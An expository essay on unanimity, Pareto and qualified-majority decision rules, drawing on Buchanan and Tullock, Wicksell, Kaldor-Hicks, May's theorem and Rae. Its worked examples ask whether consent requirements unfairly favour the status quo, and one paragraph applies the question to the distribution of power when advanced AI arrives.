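# Pareto and Unanimity Decision Rules as a Privilege for the Status Quo

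## What do Pareto and unanimity rules require, and what counts as the status quo?

Under a unanimity rule, a proposal passes only if every member of the group accepts it, so each member has a veto. Ordinary contracts work this way, since neither party can rewrite one alone, and some international bodies make some or all of their decisions like this. The closely related Pareto criterion, named after Vilfredo Pareto (1848–1923), lets economists judge some changes to be improvements without weighing one person's gain against another's loss. Both are appealing because nobody has to bear the burden of a plan they reject. But both define "better" and "worse" relative to wherever people happen to start.

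A Pareto improvement is a change that makes at least one person better off and nobody worse off, by their own lights. A state is Pareto-optimal when no Pareto improvement is possible from it. The economists James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock set out both notions with some care in *Majority Rule, Game Theory, and Pareto Optimality*, a chapter of their book *The Calculus of Consent* (1962). On their account each individual is the only judge of his own welfare; no outside observer can measure it, let alone add it to anyone else's. They also warn against a common mistake. Improvement belongs to changes and optimality to states, and a move from a state that is not optimal to one that is may still leave somebody worse off. (Buchanan and Tullock do not help matters by calling improving changes "Pareto-optimal" as well. The usual practice now is to keep the word for states.)

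Qualified majority rules set a threshold above one half but short of unanimity, such as two thirds. In the chapter *The Costs of Decision-Making*, Buchanan and Tullock mention towns where any 20 per cent of nearby property owners can block an exception to the zoning rules, so at least 80 per cent must accept it.

### Three parties and two starting points

Suppose three parties, A, B and C, live under an arrangement S = (6, 3, 1), where the numbers show how much each party values what it gets, in that order. The values are in units that one party can transfer to another, like money. Someone proposes X = (7, 4, 2) and someone else proposes Y = (5, 7, 6). Each party accepts any proposal that leaves it no worse off and, for now, votes honestly.

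If S is the status quo, X passes because everyone gains 1. Y fails because A would drop from 6 to 5, even though B and C would gain a combined 9. Under a two-thirds majority, B and C could pass Y over A's objection.

If the parties start instead at S' = (2, 4, 4), C blocks X, which would halve its holding, and Y passes because everyone gains. The rule, the proposals, the voters and the total of 10 are the same as before, and only the initial distribution has changed.

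| Starting point | Proposal | Change for A, B, C | Result under unanimity |
|---|---|---|---|
| S = (6, 3, 1) | X = (7, 4, 2) | +1, +1, +1 | Passes |
| S = (6, 3, 1) | Y = (5, 7, 6) | −1, +4, +5 | A blocks |
| S = (6, 3, 1) | Y, and C pays A 2: (7, 7, 4) | +1, +4, +3 | Passes |
| S' = (2, 4, 4) | X = (7, 4, 2) | +5, 0, −2 | C blocks |
| S' = (2, 4, 4) | Y = (5, 7, 6) | +3, +3, +2 | Passes |

The third row shows how B and C can get A to accept Y. If C gives A 2 units out of its own gain, Y becomes (7, 7, 4), and all three accept it because the payment changes the terms A objected to.

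The example also shows the reason for Buchanan and Tullock's warning. If payments are impossible, X and Y are both Pareto-optimal among these four states and S is not. Moving from S to Y therefore replaces a non-optimal state with an optimal one, but it is not a Pareto improvement because A loses. Whether a state is optimal also depends on which alternatives are available. If payments are possible, X is no longer optimal, because (7, 7, 4) leaves A as well off as X does and the others better off.

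The vetoes apply only to departures from S. C gets 1 at S without having been asked to agree to it. The political scientist Douglas Rae went further in *The Limits of Consensual Decision* (1975), arguing that a universal right of consent is impossible because some people will always be subject to the authority of others.

### The vote as a test

In real life no table of payoffs shows whether a change is a Pareto improvement, so Buchanan (1959), in *Positive Economics, Welfare Economics, and Political Economy*, proposed to find out by asking people. An economist who believes that a change would benefit everyone presents it as a hypothesis, together with payments to those who would otherwise lose. Unanimous agreement supports the hypothesis, and failure to agree counts as evidence against it. The idea goes back to the Swedish economist Knut Wicksell. According to the Fraser Institute's *The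 Essential James Buchanan* (2023), unanimity is the voting rule that would make political exchange fully analogous to market exchange.

Buchanan drew the converse as well. If no change at all can win everyone's consent, the present state counts as Pareto-optimal.

In *The Rule of Unanimity*, also from *The Calculus of Consent*, Buchanan and Tullock distinguish between using unanimity to test whether a change is an improvement and using it as a decision rule. A person may hold that only general agreement can show a change to be an improvement, and still prefer majority voting for most public business because unanimous agreement takes so much time and effort to reach. But once a majority is enough, its members don't need to make the compromises that would have won over the rest, so nobody learns whether such compromises existed.

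A refusal is weak evidence that a change would harm someone. A would gain from the offer of 2 units for consenting to move from S to Y, since A would break even at 1. But A may refuse and wait for more, because B and C together could pay as much as 9 and be no worse off than at S, which would give A the whole benefit of the change. Buchanan and Tullock describe how parties hide their true preferences to get a larger share, and how the most stubborn may hold out for everything. They think rational parties will eventually agree, since the gains remain available until someone takes them, but they admit that the haggling may use up more than the agreement is worth. Until the parties agree, an outsider sees only a failed vote, and might wrongly conclude that Y with payments would harm somebody. The 80 per cent rule for zoning weakens the hold-out's position, because the others can proceed without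 him.

An acceptance is better evidence, but it shows only that each party *expects* to be no worse off. Expectations can be wrong, and two people can agree precisely because at least one of them is wrong. In *Utilitarian Aggregation of Beliefs and Tastes*, Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler (2004) imagine two gentlemen who consent to a duel. Each values winning at 1, not fighting at 0 and dying at −5, so he prefers to fight if he thinks his chance of winning is above five sixths, or about 83 per cent. Each puts his own chance at 85 per cent or more. Both therefore prefer the duel, and on a mechanical reading of the Pareto criterion, society should prefer it too.

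The two men's beliefs cannot both be true. If they agreed on a probability *q* that the first man wins, the first would expect 6*q* − 5 from the duel and the second 1 − 6*q*. These add up to −4, so whatever the value of *q*, at least one of them would decline to fight. Gilboa and his colleagues claim that the men's agreement to fight gives society no reason to favour the duel, though they do not conclude that someone should forbid it. They would apply the Pareto condition only to choices on which people hold identical beliefs.

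The philosopher and economist Philippe Mongin had already called such agreement "spurious unanimity" in *Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle* (2015), a paper that had circulated unpublished since 1997. His example is a bridge between a poor, traditional country and a rich, fast-changing neighbour. One camp in the poor country wants the bridge because it expects it to sweep away the old way of life. The other camp treasures the old way of life and wants the bridge because it expects a little more convenience and no threat to tradition. Whichever forecast proves right, one camp will have voted for something it did not want. Mongin thinks an international organisation that funds bridges should not base its case on this unanimity. *Reservation of Judgment and Robust Collective Decisions* (2025) extends the problem to people who hold a set of probabilities instead of one, and finds that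 their agreement can be spurious even when they all hold the same set.

Mongin gives a stranger case, in which nobody's values conflict. An urn holds many black balls and a few white ones. Two people each draw a ball, look at it, put it back and say whether the number of white balls drawn is more likely odd or even. Anyone who draws white will assume that the other drew black, and will answer "odd". If both answer "odd", a listener can work out that both drew white, so the number is two, which is even. Both speakers were honest and reasoned correctly from what they knew, but their unanimous answer was wrong. They would have corrected themselves if each had heard the other's answer first, which is a fair argument for talking before voting.

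Some votes also do not express a preference at all. Mongin points out that a group may unanimously elect a candidate for tactical reasons even though some of the voters like him least. In *Consensus, efficiency, and contractarian justification* (1993), Geoffrey Brennan and Loren Lomasky argue that voters in large electorates generally use the ballot largely to express themselves, so votes do not reveal preferences the way purchases do. They find that requiring unanimity does not help. Even a sincere preference may not match what is good for a person, as with a smoker's desire for cigarettes.

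These objections weaken unanimity more as a test of whether a change benefits everyone than as a veto. The bridge may disappoint half the country, but no one will have voted against it. Unanimity protects people from being overruled even when they misjudge what they are voting for, but it cannot guarantee that they will be glad of the result.

### Compensation that someone pays, and compensation that someone could pay

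C's payment of 2 turned Y into something that everyone accepts. What if C keeps the money?

Many economists would still call the move from S to Y an improvement by the Kaldor-Hicks test, which Nicholas Kaldor and John Hicks proposed in 1939. Under this test, a change is desirable if those who gain *could* compensate those who lose and still come out ahead. Feldman explains in *Kaldor-Hicks compensation* that the compensation only has to be possible, and nobody has to pay it. Kaldor's example was Britain's 1846 repeal of the Corn Laws, which harmed landowners and helped people who bought bread. The encyclopedia article *Welfare Economics* traces his note to a dispute with Roy Harrod, who had argued that one could speak of a gain to the whole community only by treating everyone affected as in some sense equal. Kaldor thought he could avoid comparing people by showing only that the gains would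 cover the losses. He considered whether the landlords should actually be compensated a political question on which an economist as such had little to say.

B and C together gain 9 from Y and A loses 1, so Y passes the Kaldor-Hicks test even though A is left at 5. Because all the numbers are in one currency, the test amounts to comparing totals, and the starting point doesn't affect the result. Y's total of 18 is higher than X's 13, and both are higher than 10, whether the parties begin at S or at S'. The test therefore doesn't privilege the starting point or protect A.

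The test can give contradictory results outside such examples. Tibor Scitovsky showed in 1941 that when a change brings more of one good and less of another, both the change and its reversal can pass. Each state then counts as better than the other, which he reasonably called absurd.

Pareto argued in an 1894 article that compensation should count in economic policy only if it is actually paid, according to Kemp and Pezanis-Christou (1999), although writers have sometimes credited him with an early version of the test. Buchanan also thought compensation had to be paid, writing in 1959 that "only through the compensation device can appropriate criteria for 'improvement' be discovered" (quoted in Students For Liberty 2024). In the example, everyone can see that A loses 1 from Y. Real parties can claim any loss they like, and A's acceptance of a payment is the only sign an outsider gets that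 it covers the damage.

Under a unanimity rule, who compensates whom can depend on the starting point. Buchanan and Tullock discuss a factory whose smoke dirties the surrounding houses. Their unanimous solution is to tax the householders to subsidise the factory's smoke-abatement equipment. They pay because the factory starts out free to emit smoke. If the householders had started with a right to clean air, the factory might have paid for the equipment.

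### Status quo and default

So far S has stood for both the status quo and the default. The status quo is the arrangement in force when someone makes a proposal. The default is what happens if nobody makes a decision. The two are the same when rules are permanent and the world is stable, but they differ when a rule expires or when circumstances change while the rule stays the same.

Suppose the status quo, S = (6, 3, 1), rests on an agreement that lapses at the end of the year, and that without a new one the parties will fall to the default, S' = (2, 4, 4). Someone now proposes Y, which gives A 5. A prefers its present 6, but refusing Y would leave it with 2, so it accepts. Y passes unanimously although it leaves A worse off than it is today. The vote shows only that Y improves on the default.

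Renewing S is now a proposal like any other, and B and C will both reject it. A has the same veto and the same preferences as before, but its veto now secures only 2, down from 6 while the agreement was permanent, because S is no longer the default.

Changing circumstances can do the same without any expiry date. Suppose the rule is that each party keeps what its own land yields, and a river shifts course, changing the yields from (6, 3, 1) to (2, 4, 4). A is 4 worse off although the rule is still in force, and its veto could not prevent the loss because there was no vote. If A then asks for its old share back, it needs the consent of B and C, who would lose by giving it up.

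The same structure raises a question about advanced AI, meaning AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people do. Such systems might make possible changes to civilization that affect everyone and that nobody could easily undo. One safeguard would be to require everyone's consent before anyone carries out such a change. People would then cast their vetoes from the positions they held when advanced AI arrived, so the distribution of wealth and power on that date would serve as S. Would the requirement lock in that distribution, making it practically irreversible for a very long time? Or would payments and bargaining move the world away from it, or the default shift while nobody decided? If the distribution did change, who would benefit?

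## Why would anyone require everyone's consent, and what does it cost?

The economic case for unanimity began with taxes. A shopper can refuse to pay more for something than he thinks it is worth, but a parliament can tax him for a canal he has no use for. Knut Wicksell wanted to give taxpayers the shopper's protection. His 1896 essay, "A New Principle of Just Taxation", proposed that parliament should vote on each item of spending together with the taxes to pay for it, and that a package should pass only if everyone, or nearly everyone, agreed.

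Wicksell was an unlikely advocate of vetoes. Thomas (2023), in *Knut Wicksell*, describes a mathematician and agitator who came late to economics, campaigned for birth control, free schooling and universal suffrage, and spent two months in prison for a lecture that offended Christians. He also wanted the state to do more and thought his rule would help. He believed that many useful public institutions met bitter opposition because people feared paying for other people's benefits, and that most of this opposition would disappear once each person could be certain of never paying a larger share than he, or his group through its representative, had accepted.

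### Wicksell's argument

Suppose three fishing villages are considering a lighthouse that costs 90. The largest village values it at 60, the middle one at 33 and the smallest at 12, for a total of 105. If each village paid 30, the smallest would lose 18 and object. But if they paid 50, 30 and 10, all three would gain. A split that benefits everyone exists whenever the total value exceeds the cost.

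Now suppose the values are 35, 35 and 5. No split of a bill of 90 can satisfy everyone, because the lighthouse is worth only 75 to the villages together. Two villages could still approve it by majority vote with equal shares. Each of them would gain 5, and the smallest village would lose 25.

Wicksell concluded that a project worth its cost can always win unanimous support in theory and nearly unanimous support in practice. He wrote that if parliament looks for an acceptable way to divide the cost and cannot find one, this is the only possible proof that the project is not worth its cost, and parliament should reject it. Taxes approved this way would be just in the same way as a price that buyer and seller have both accepted, but he insisted that this holds only if people held their property justly to begin with.

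His argument also explains why spending and taxes belong in one vote. If the villages decided to build the lighthouse before discussing how to raise 90, no village could compare its benefit with its bill. Thomas notes that governments now commonly consider the two separately. In *The Impossible Unanimity*, Filoso (2026) counts sixteen American states that require more than a simple majority to raise taxes, including California (two thirds) and Arkansas (three quarters). Those thresholds resemble Wicksell's, but they apply only to revenue, so they separate two decisions he wanted parliament to make together.

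The weakness is that nobody can see all three figures, 60, 33 and 12. Each village knows only its own, and has a reason to understate it, because a lighthouse guides every boat, whoever paid for it. If the villages report 52, 28 and 9, the total is 89, which is 1 too little, and a lighthouse worth 105 is not built. This happens even though no village understated its figure by more than 8.

In 1919 Wicksell's student Erik Lindahl worked out the ideal arrangement, in which each citizen pays a personal price equal to what a little more of the public good is worth to him, and the prices together cover the cost. As Filoso points out, this works only if people report their valuations truthfully. Later theorists proved that no rule for public goods can always choose the efficient amount, make honesty the best strategy and balance its budget. Even with just one buyer and one seller, no self-financing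 procedure can guarantee every trade from which both would gain if each keeps his valuation private and may walk away. A failed vote therefore does not prove, as Wicksell thought, that a project is worth less than it costs.

Wicksell listed obstruction by a minority with a veto among the sources of political injustice, along with the excessive influence of the wealthy and the tyranny of accidental majorities. He therefore accepted approximate unanimity as a reasonable alternative, and Filoso mentions qualified majorities such as three quarters and seven eighths. In his essay, Wicksell also exempted spending that the state already owes to third parties. For example, if parliament cannot agree on a tax to cover the interest on government debt, the government must still pay the interest.

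Wicksell also cared about who would hold the veto. Blankart (1998), in *Was Knut Wicksell a conservative or a radical?*, notes that he combined the unanimity requirement with a general right to vote and proportional representation. Giving every member a veto protects property owners when they alone sit in parliament, but once the poor have their share of the seats, they can use it to refuse taxes for services that mostly benefit the rich. Blankart considers the proposal radical for its time because it would have helped to shift the burden of taxation from the poor to the rich.

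### The cost of being overruled

Wicksell accepted less than unanimity as a concession to practice. In *The Calculus of Consent*, Buchanan and Tullock (1962) gave a theory of when that concession is worth making. They asked what share of a group a rational person would want a decision to require if he had to choose the rule before knowing which proposals would come up.

Such a person faces two kinds of cost. External costs are the losses he expects from decisions that others take against his wishes. Decision costs are the time, effort and bargaining needed to reach the required agreement. Requiring more people to agree lowers external costs and raises decision costs.

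External costs are highest when any one person can order action on behalf of the whole group. Buchanan and Tullock imagine a town where any resident can have his street repaired at public expense, and the property tax adjusts automatically to pay for it. To put numbers on it, suppose the town has 100 landowners, each with a stretch of road that costs 1,000 to repair. Each repair adds only 10 to a landowner's tax, so he will order one for his own stretch even if it is worth only 200 to him. When all 100 landowners do this, each pays 1,000 for a repair worth 200.

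A higher threshold leaves fewer people in the outvoted minority, and makes each person less likely to be there. Some risk remains until the rule requires everyone. Buchanan and Tullock give the example of an oil field with many owners who all drain the same pool. An owner with unusually modern equipment may welcome a collective limit on drilling, since his neighbours' wells reduce what is left for him. But if a majority sets the quotas, it may choose limits that suit its own equipment, and he will have to comply. Under unanimity he would refuse any quota that left him worse off, so his expected external costs are zero. (That zero covers only the harm from decisions the group takes, and critics object that the model ignores the harm of inaction.)

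Economists had long used the idea of external costs for things like the soot that a factory drops on its neighbours' laundry. Buchanan and Tullock were surprised that almost nobody had applied it to politics. Someone who is taxed against his will for another person's road also bears a cost that other people's choices impose on him. Buchanan and Tullock thought that collective decisions could impose much larger losses than private ones, because property law limits what private people can do to each other but sets much vaguer limits on the state.

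Buchanan and Tullock argue that if reaching agreement took no time or effort, every rational person would want unanimity. A collective decision would then be a contract among all the members, and nobody would choose a system that could coerce them. On this account, coercion is worth accepting only because it reduces bargaining. They mention that towns without an official fire service organise voluntary fire departments. A town might still reasonably prefer an official one under majority control if organising it that way takes much less effort and the risk of an unwelcome tax bill is small.

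The argument assumes that people's interests differ. If everyone wanted the same common good and could easily tell what it was, the most efficient arrangement would be to let one person decide everything. Buchanan and Tullock think that many writers on politics assume such a common good without noticing that this removes most of the case for elaborate democratic procedures.

### Why the last votes cost the most

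Agreement can be hard to reach even when everyone would gain from it, because each party may bluff to get a larger share. A, for example, might hold out for more than 2 units. Buchanan and Tullock illustrate this problem and a partial remedy with two people who trade apples and coconuts.

The two can reduce the haggling by trading in small steps. After a modest first exchange, both are better off and less remains to fight over, so each has less to gain from bluffing in the next round. Larger groups can do the same if they can break a big decision into small ones, but not if the decision is all or nothing.

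Competitive markets avoid most haggling because buyers and sellers have alternatives. A buyer who refuses the going price gets no concession, because the seller can sell to someone else. But citizens of a single state have to reach agreement with each other unless they are willing to emigrate.

Buchanan and Tullock cite laboratory experiments by Sidney Siegel and Lawrence Fouraker, published in 1960, as strong support for the prediction that two bargainers will reach a deal that leaves no further mutual gain. The experiments provide little evidence about larger groups, which matter more for choosing a voting rule. For those groups, Buchanan and Tullock appeal to everyday experience with committees of different sizes and to an argument about incentives.

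When two people bargain, either can destroy the whole gain by refusing, and both know whose fault it was. With three, one refusal still destroys the whole gain, but each person bears less of the responsibility for failure and is less sure what the others will do, so he is slower to make concessions. Buchanan and Tullock expect the cost to each participant to keep rising as the group grows, probably at an increasing rate.

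Unanimity makes decisions hard to reach partly because it lets every member hold out for more. A group of 51 in which all must agree and a group of 100 in which any 51 can decide both need 51 yes votes. In the group of 51, every member can block the decision and can therefore demand a lot in return for their vote. In the group of 100, the majority can replace a member who demands too much with one of the 49 people outside it.

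A threshold just below unanimity greatly weakens holdouts, because another member's consent can substitute for theirs. Suppose ten landowners would gain 100 by developing their land together. If all ten must sign, any one of them can block the whole gain. If nine signatures are enough, a landowner who refuses alone blocks nothing and needs an ally before anyone has to offer him more. Buchanan and Tullock therefore expect decision costs to fall steeply as soon as the threshold drops below 100 per cent. They suggest that moving from unanimity to a rule of, for example, 90 per cent may reduce a member's bargaining costs by more than it raises his expected losses from being in the outvoted tenth.

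They add in a note, however, that people who enjoy political discussion for its own sake would count decision costs less heavily and choose more inclusive rules.

### Choosing the threshold

The best rule for a given kind of decision minimizes the sum of external costs and decision costs. Let *s* be the share of the group that must agree, from 0 to 1. Suppose a person expects external costs of 100(1 − *s*)² and decision costs of 40*s*⁴. The numbers are invented, but the curves have the usual shape, with external costs falling to zero at unanimity and decision costs rising ever more steeply towards it.

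The total is lowest where a slight increase in *s* raises decision costs by as much as it lowers external costs. Decision costs rise by 160*s*³ per unit of *s*, and external costs fall by 200(1 − *s*). These rates are equal at *s* ≈ 0.71, so the best rule requires the consent of about 71 per cent of the group.

Suppose bargaining becomes easier, perhaps because the group is smaller or its members know each other better, and decision costs fall to a fifth of their previous level, 8*s*⁴. The same calculation then gives *s* ≈ 0.89.

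| Share required | External costs | Decision costs at 40*s*⁴ | Total | Decision costs at 8*s*⁴ | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 25.0 | 2.5 | 27.5 | 0.5 | 25.5 |
| 0.67 | 11.1 | 7.9 | 19.0 | 1.6 | 12.7 |
| 0.71 | 8.4 | 10.2 | 18.6 | 2.0 | 10.4 |
| 0.80 | 4.0 | 16.4 | 20.4 | 3.3 | 7.3 |
| 0.89 | 1.2 | 25.1 | 26.3 | 5.0 | 6.2 |
| 1.00 | 0.0 | 40.0 | 40.0 | 8.0 | 8.0 |

When bargaining costs are high, unanimity costs more than twice as much as the best rule, and even a bare majority is better. When they are low, a bare majority costs about four times as much as the best rule, while unanimity costs only 1.8 more. The threshold need not be exact, since a two-thirds rule does almost as well as the ideal 71 per cent when bargaining costs are high.

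Different kinds of decisions carry different costs, so they should have different rules. Buchanan and Tullock would let a single official decide matters such as where to put a traffic light, since a bad choice would do hardly anyone much harm. But where a decision could change basic rights or property that the community has already settled, they expect people to fear confiscation under almost any rule. A person may then accept very high bargaining costs to make sure that nobody can act without his consent.

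The best rule also depends on the size of the community. A simple majority needs 51 people in a community of 100 and 501 in a community of 1,000. If a bad decision would hurt an individual about as much in either place, the smaller community can manage a more demanding rule because fewer people have to agree. Buchanan and Tullock therefore want to place each collective activity in the smallest unit that contains most of its effects. Having several small units also gives a dissatisfied person somewhere else to go, which limits how much a majority can harm him and how much a stubborn minority can gain by holding out.

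The most awkward case is a society whose members differ sharply in their values. They have the most to fear from being overruled, so they want something close to unanimity, but they also find it hardest to agree. Buchanan and Tullock argue that such a society should do fewer things collectively. They thought that Sweden, with its relatively uniform population, could reasonably put many activities under collective control that India, Switzerland or the United States should leave in private hands. This advice is of little use when an issue will affect everyone whether or not they decide on it together.

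### Curves with no middle

The example has a best threshold between 0 and 1 because of the shapes of the curves. External costs of 100(1 − *s*)² flatten out near unanimity. Moving from 99 to 100 per cent removes an external cost of only 0.01 and adds about 1.6 in decision costs, so unanimity can never be the best rule in this example as long as bargaining has any cost. Someone who expects to lose his house under a 99 per cent rule, but not under unanimity, would draw an external cost curve that is steeper near unanimity.

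*The Ambiguity of Determining the Optimal Majority* (Nguyen, 2024) shows that if total cost peaks somewhere in the middle of the range of possible rules, the rule with the lowest total cost lies at one of the two ends. Nguyen uses Buchanan and Tullock's own case of threatened property rights, where external costs stay high over most of the range and drop sharply only when nearly everyone must agree.

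Suppose external costs are 100(1 − *s*⁴) and decision costs are 40*s*⁴, as before. The total is then 100 − 60*s*⁴, which falls as *s* rises, so unanimity (*s* = 1) is best, with a total cost of 40. The 71 per cent rule that was best before now costs about 85. If decision costs are 120*s*⁴, the total is 100 + 20*s*⁴, and the best threshold is 0. If they are 100*s*⁴, the total is 100 at every threshold, so all the rules are equally good in the model. The group then needs some other standard for choosing a rule, or further bargaining about the rule itself.

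Nguyen interprets a threshold of 0 as leaving the matter to private choice. This does not quite fit the original model, in which the low end is a rule that lets any one person act for everybody. Buchanan and Tullock thought that rule considerably worse than private choice. But Nguyen's interpretation restores the option of not deciding collectively, which they also took seriously.

Decision costs also may not rise steeply as the required majority approaches unanimity. Nguyen suggests that a hesitant voter may be hard to persuade when few others support a proposal and easier when many do, so the last votes could be the easiest to win. His example is the long record of near-unanimous votes in Communist regimes, where ruling-party members could see how their colleagues voted and risked their careers by dissenting. He presents this as a case where unanimity is optimal from the party's perspective.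 But intimidation lowers decision costs as effectively as goodwill does, and it destroys the protection that made unanimity attractive, because a unanimity rule protects people only if they can safely vote no.

There is no agreed way to measure the two curves for a real group, so the model is more useful for explaining which way a threshold should move, for example downwards when bargaining becomes harder, than for deciding whether a parliament should require 60 or 75 per cent.

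### Unanimity for choosing the rules

If different decisions call for different thresholds, people need a rule for choosing the thresholds. Buchanan and Tullock think that rule should be unanimity. Niclas Berggren (The Independent Review, 2014) describes two levels in their theory. At the constitutional level, people choose the rules, and everyone's agreement makes the resulting institutions legitimate. In ordinary politics, they decide particular matters under those rules, usually by less than unanimity.

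Bargaining over rules should be easier because people do not know how the rules will affect them. Buchanan and Tullock suppose that each person is "wholly uncertain" about his future role. He may be in the majority on roads and in the minority on schools, so he judges a voting rule by how he expects to do over many decisions.

Suppose a group of ten expects many proposals, each of which would give seven members a gain of 2 and three members a loss of 1. Under a 70 per cent rule, a member who is equally likely to be any of the ten can expect 0.7 × 2 − 0.3 × 1 = 1.1 from each proposal. Under unanimity, the seven would have to compensate the three, which would leave the average gain at 1.1 before bargaining is taken into account. If bargaining reduces each member's gain by 0.5, unanimity yields only 0.6. All ten members would therefore choose the 70 per cent rule out of self-interest, without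 having to weigh one person's gain against another's loss.

Other proposals would do more harm than good. If one brought seven members a gain of 1 each and the other three a loss of 5 each, the 70 per cent rule would let it pass, and the average member would lose 0.8. The larger the share of such proposals a sensible person expects, the higher the threshold he will want.

In this way, people can agree unanimously to let majorities overrule them. Buchanan and Tullock acknowledge that the outcome will fail the Pareto test on particular occasions, because the three losers receive nothing. The defence is that each of them expected to come out ahead over the series.

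The defence weakens when people can predict whether they will win or lose. A member who knows he will always be among the three expects to lose 1 on each proposal and will refuse the 70 per cent rule. Real people know a good deal about their prospects. Landlords have a fair idea which side they will be on in a vote on rents, and members of a small religious minority do not expect to be in the majority on questions of worship. The assumption of uncertainty becomes more plausible the longer the rule lasts and the more varied the decisions it covers.

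A series of decisions also lets a person who loses one vote hope to win later ones, and over time his gains may outweigh his losses. After a single irreversible decision, a loser has no later vote in which to recover. People might still accept majority rule for such a decision as a gamble, but their whole result would depend on one vote.

Uncertainty about one's own position does not remove every disagreement either. Berggren cites a distinction that Buchanan and Viktor Vanberg drew in 1989 between what people want from a constitution and what they predict it will do. Two people who both want a prosperous country and do not know their future place in it can still disagree about whether a second legislative chamber would help. Research has not settled such questions. Berggren reports that some studies link a stronger second chamber with smaller government, while another links strong veto players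 with larger government.

Few people have ever voted on the constitution they live under. Berggren describes the unanimous consent in the theory as "symbolic or conceptual", and Buchanan and Tullock ask only what a rational person would accept. That may be a good argument for a constitution, but it gives no one an actual veto. Under Wicksell's proposal, taxpayers could have vetoed any package through their representatives.

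### When a measure that everyone favours fails

So far payments have been the remedy for vetoes, since those who would gain can use them to win the consent of those who would lose. But payments can also hinder agreement. *The Disunity of Unanimity* (Klick and Parisi 2003) compares the effects of unanimity under different assumptions about payments and transaction costs (the costs of arranging a deal).

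Klick and Parisi consider unanimity the best voting rule if bargaining is free and members cannot pay each other. A veto is then the only protection for those who would lose.

If members can pay each other and bargaining is still free, the voting rule doesn't affect which measure the group finally adopts. For example, the unprofitable lighthouse isn't built under either rule. Under unanimity, the smallest village blocks it. Under majority rule, the two larger villages would each gain 5 by building it, but the smallest would lose 25, so it can pay them 6 each to drop the plan. The rule does determine who pays, and majority rule leaves the smallest village 12 poorer.

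Klick and Parisi argue that a unanimity rule may defeat a measure that every member favours in principle, because in real life members can pay each other and bargaining takes time and effort. For example, ten neighbours might each gain 20 from a new well after paying an equal share of the cost, so nobody needs compensation. But under a unanimity rule, each neighbour can refuse to sign unless the others pay him something extra, and each has a reason to try, because the well is worth 180 to the other nine. If the time and trouble of bargaining outweigh the gain of 20 for each neighbour, they would do better to give up, and the well would not be built.

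If payments were impossible, all ten would sign. So payments, which can win consent for a measure that would otherwise leave a few people worse off, can also block a measure that harms nobody. Wicksell's inference fails here even more plainly than it does when people understate their valuations, because nobody disputes how to divide the cost, and the first division anyone proposed would have left everyone better off.

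Klick and Parisi conclude that constitution writers should look for rules that lead to unanimous outcomes, even if those rules don't require unanimity. The neighbours might do better to require nine signatures. The tenth neighbour would then have no reason to hold out and would probably sign too.

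## Does a consent requirement favour existing arrangements unfairly?

If the ten neighbours can't agree on a new well, they keep using their existing water supply, although none of them voted for that either. Critics of unanimity call this a privilege for the status quo. Munger and Vanberg (2021) argue in *Contractarianism, constitutionalism, and the status quo* that this complaint combines two charges that critics have often failed to separate.

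A unanimity rule can be accused of favouring the status quo over other options, and of favouring the people who like the status quo over those who don't. On a board of five that requires unanimity, the existing arrangement needs one supporter to survive, while any replacement needs five. Members who like the existing arrangement therefore get what they want more easily than members who don't, although every ballot counts the same. A rule can be open to one charge and not the other. If each member liked the status quo on some issues and disliked it on others, about as often as everyone else, unanimity would favour the status quo without favouring any member.

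### May's theorem

The mathematician Kenneth May (1952), in *A Set of Independent Necessary and Sufficient Conditions for Simple Majority Decision*, considered a group choosing between two options, x and y. Each member prefers x, prefers y or is indifferent. May set four conditions for a voting rule:

- It is decisive: every combination of votes has a result, which may be a tie.
- It is anonymous: if two members exchange ballots, the result stays the same.
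- It is neutral: if all the members reverse their preferences, the result reverses too.
- It is positively responsive: if x is tied or ahead and one member moves towards x while nobody else changes, x wins.

May proved that simple majority rule is the only rule that meets all four.

To see why, suppose that in a group of five, two members want x, two want y and one is indifferent. If they all reverse their preferences, there are still two on each side and one indifferent, so anonymity requires the same result. But neutrality requires the opposite result, so both must be ties. If the indifferent member then comes to prefer x, positive responsiveness makes x win by 3 to 2, and further votes for x cannot change that. The same reasoning applies to y.

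Any threshold above a simple majority therefore breaks one of the conditions, and in a legislature it breaks neutrality. Munger and Vanberg show this for a two-thirds rule. If three of five voters want a change and two want the status quo, the status quo stays, because three is less than two thirds of five. If everyone switches sides, neutrality requires the change to win, but it now has only two supporters, so the status quo stays again.

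A high threshold doesn't have to favour one side. An American federal jury must be unanimous either to convict or to acquit, and otherwise there is no verdict. That rule is anonymous and neutral, though it isn't positively responsive, since one juror's change of mind may not break the deadlock. The bias appears when a group treats "no decision" as a decision for one of the options. A legislature usually has to do this, because some speed limit will apply tomorrow whether or not it agrees on one. *Lecture Notes on Voting Theory* (2021) gives a version of the theorem for this situation. With an odd number of voters and two options, simple majority is the only anonymous and neutral rule that always picks a single winner and never counts extra support against an option.

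The charge about options is therefore correct. It doesn't yet show that anyone has a grievance, because a speed limit can't be wronged. People may also have good reasons to want a rule that is hard to change. Geoffrey Brennan and Buchanan argued that rules help people predict what others will do, and that every change destroys some of that information. Munger and Vanberg add an example from American law. In *Planned Parenthood v. Casey*, Justice Sandra Day O'Connor defended keeping the right to abortion partly because a generation had grown up relying on it. (The Supreme Court overruled that decision in 2022, so reliance doesn't always carry the day.)

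These are reasons for giving the status quo some extra weight. They don't say how much.

### The cost of a decision not taken

In Buchanan and Tullock's cost model, a member's external costs fall to zero under unanimity. But a farmer still suffers flooding if a neighbour vetoes a flood wall. The philosopher Brian Barry objected in *Political Argument* (1965) that people lose when a group fails to act as well as when it acts. Rae (1969) expressed this objection mathematically in *Decision-Rules and Individual Values in Constitutional Choice*.

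Rae imagines a committee member who wants to get his way as often as possible and doesn't know what proposals will come up. He is disappointed if he supports a proposal that fails, which Rae calls unwanted stability, or opposes one that passes, which is unwanted change. If the committee has five members, each equally likely to support or oppose any proposal, independently of the others, there are 32 equally likely patterns of votes.

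| Votes needed to pass | Patterns with unwanted stability | Patterns with unwanted change | Chance of getting his way |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 15 | 0.53 |
| 2 | 1 | 11 | 0.625 |
| 3 (simple majority) | 5 | 5 | 0.69 |
| 4 | 11 | 1 | 0.625 |
| 5 (unanimity) | 15 | 0 | 0.53 |

Under unanimity, the member wins in all 16 patterns where he opposes the proposal. In the 16 where he supports it, he wins only in the one where the other four also support it. That gives him 17 wins out of 32, one more than he would expect if a coin toss decided. He would win just as often under a rule that let any one member impose a change.

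Michael Taylor published a general proof in the same year. He reasoned that simple majority rule always satisfies the larger side, so no other rule can satisfy more people. Someone who is equally likely to be any member of the group therefore cannot expect to do better under another rule.

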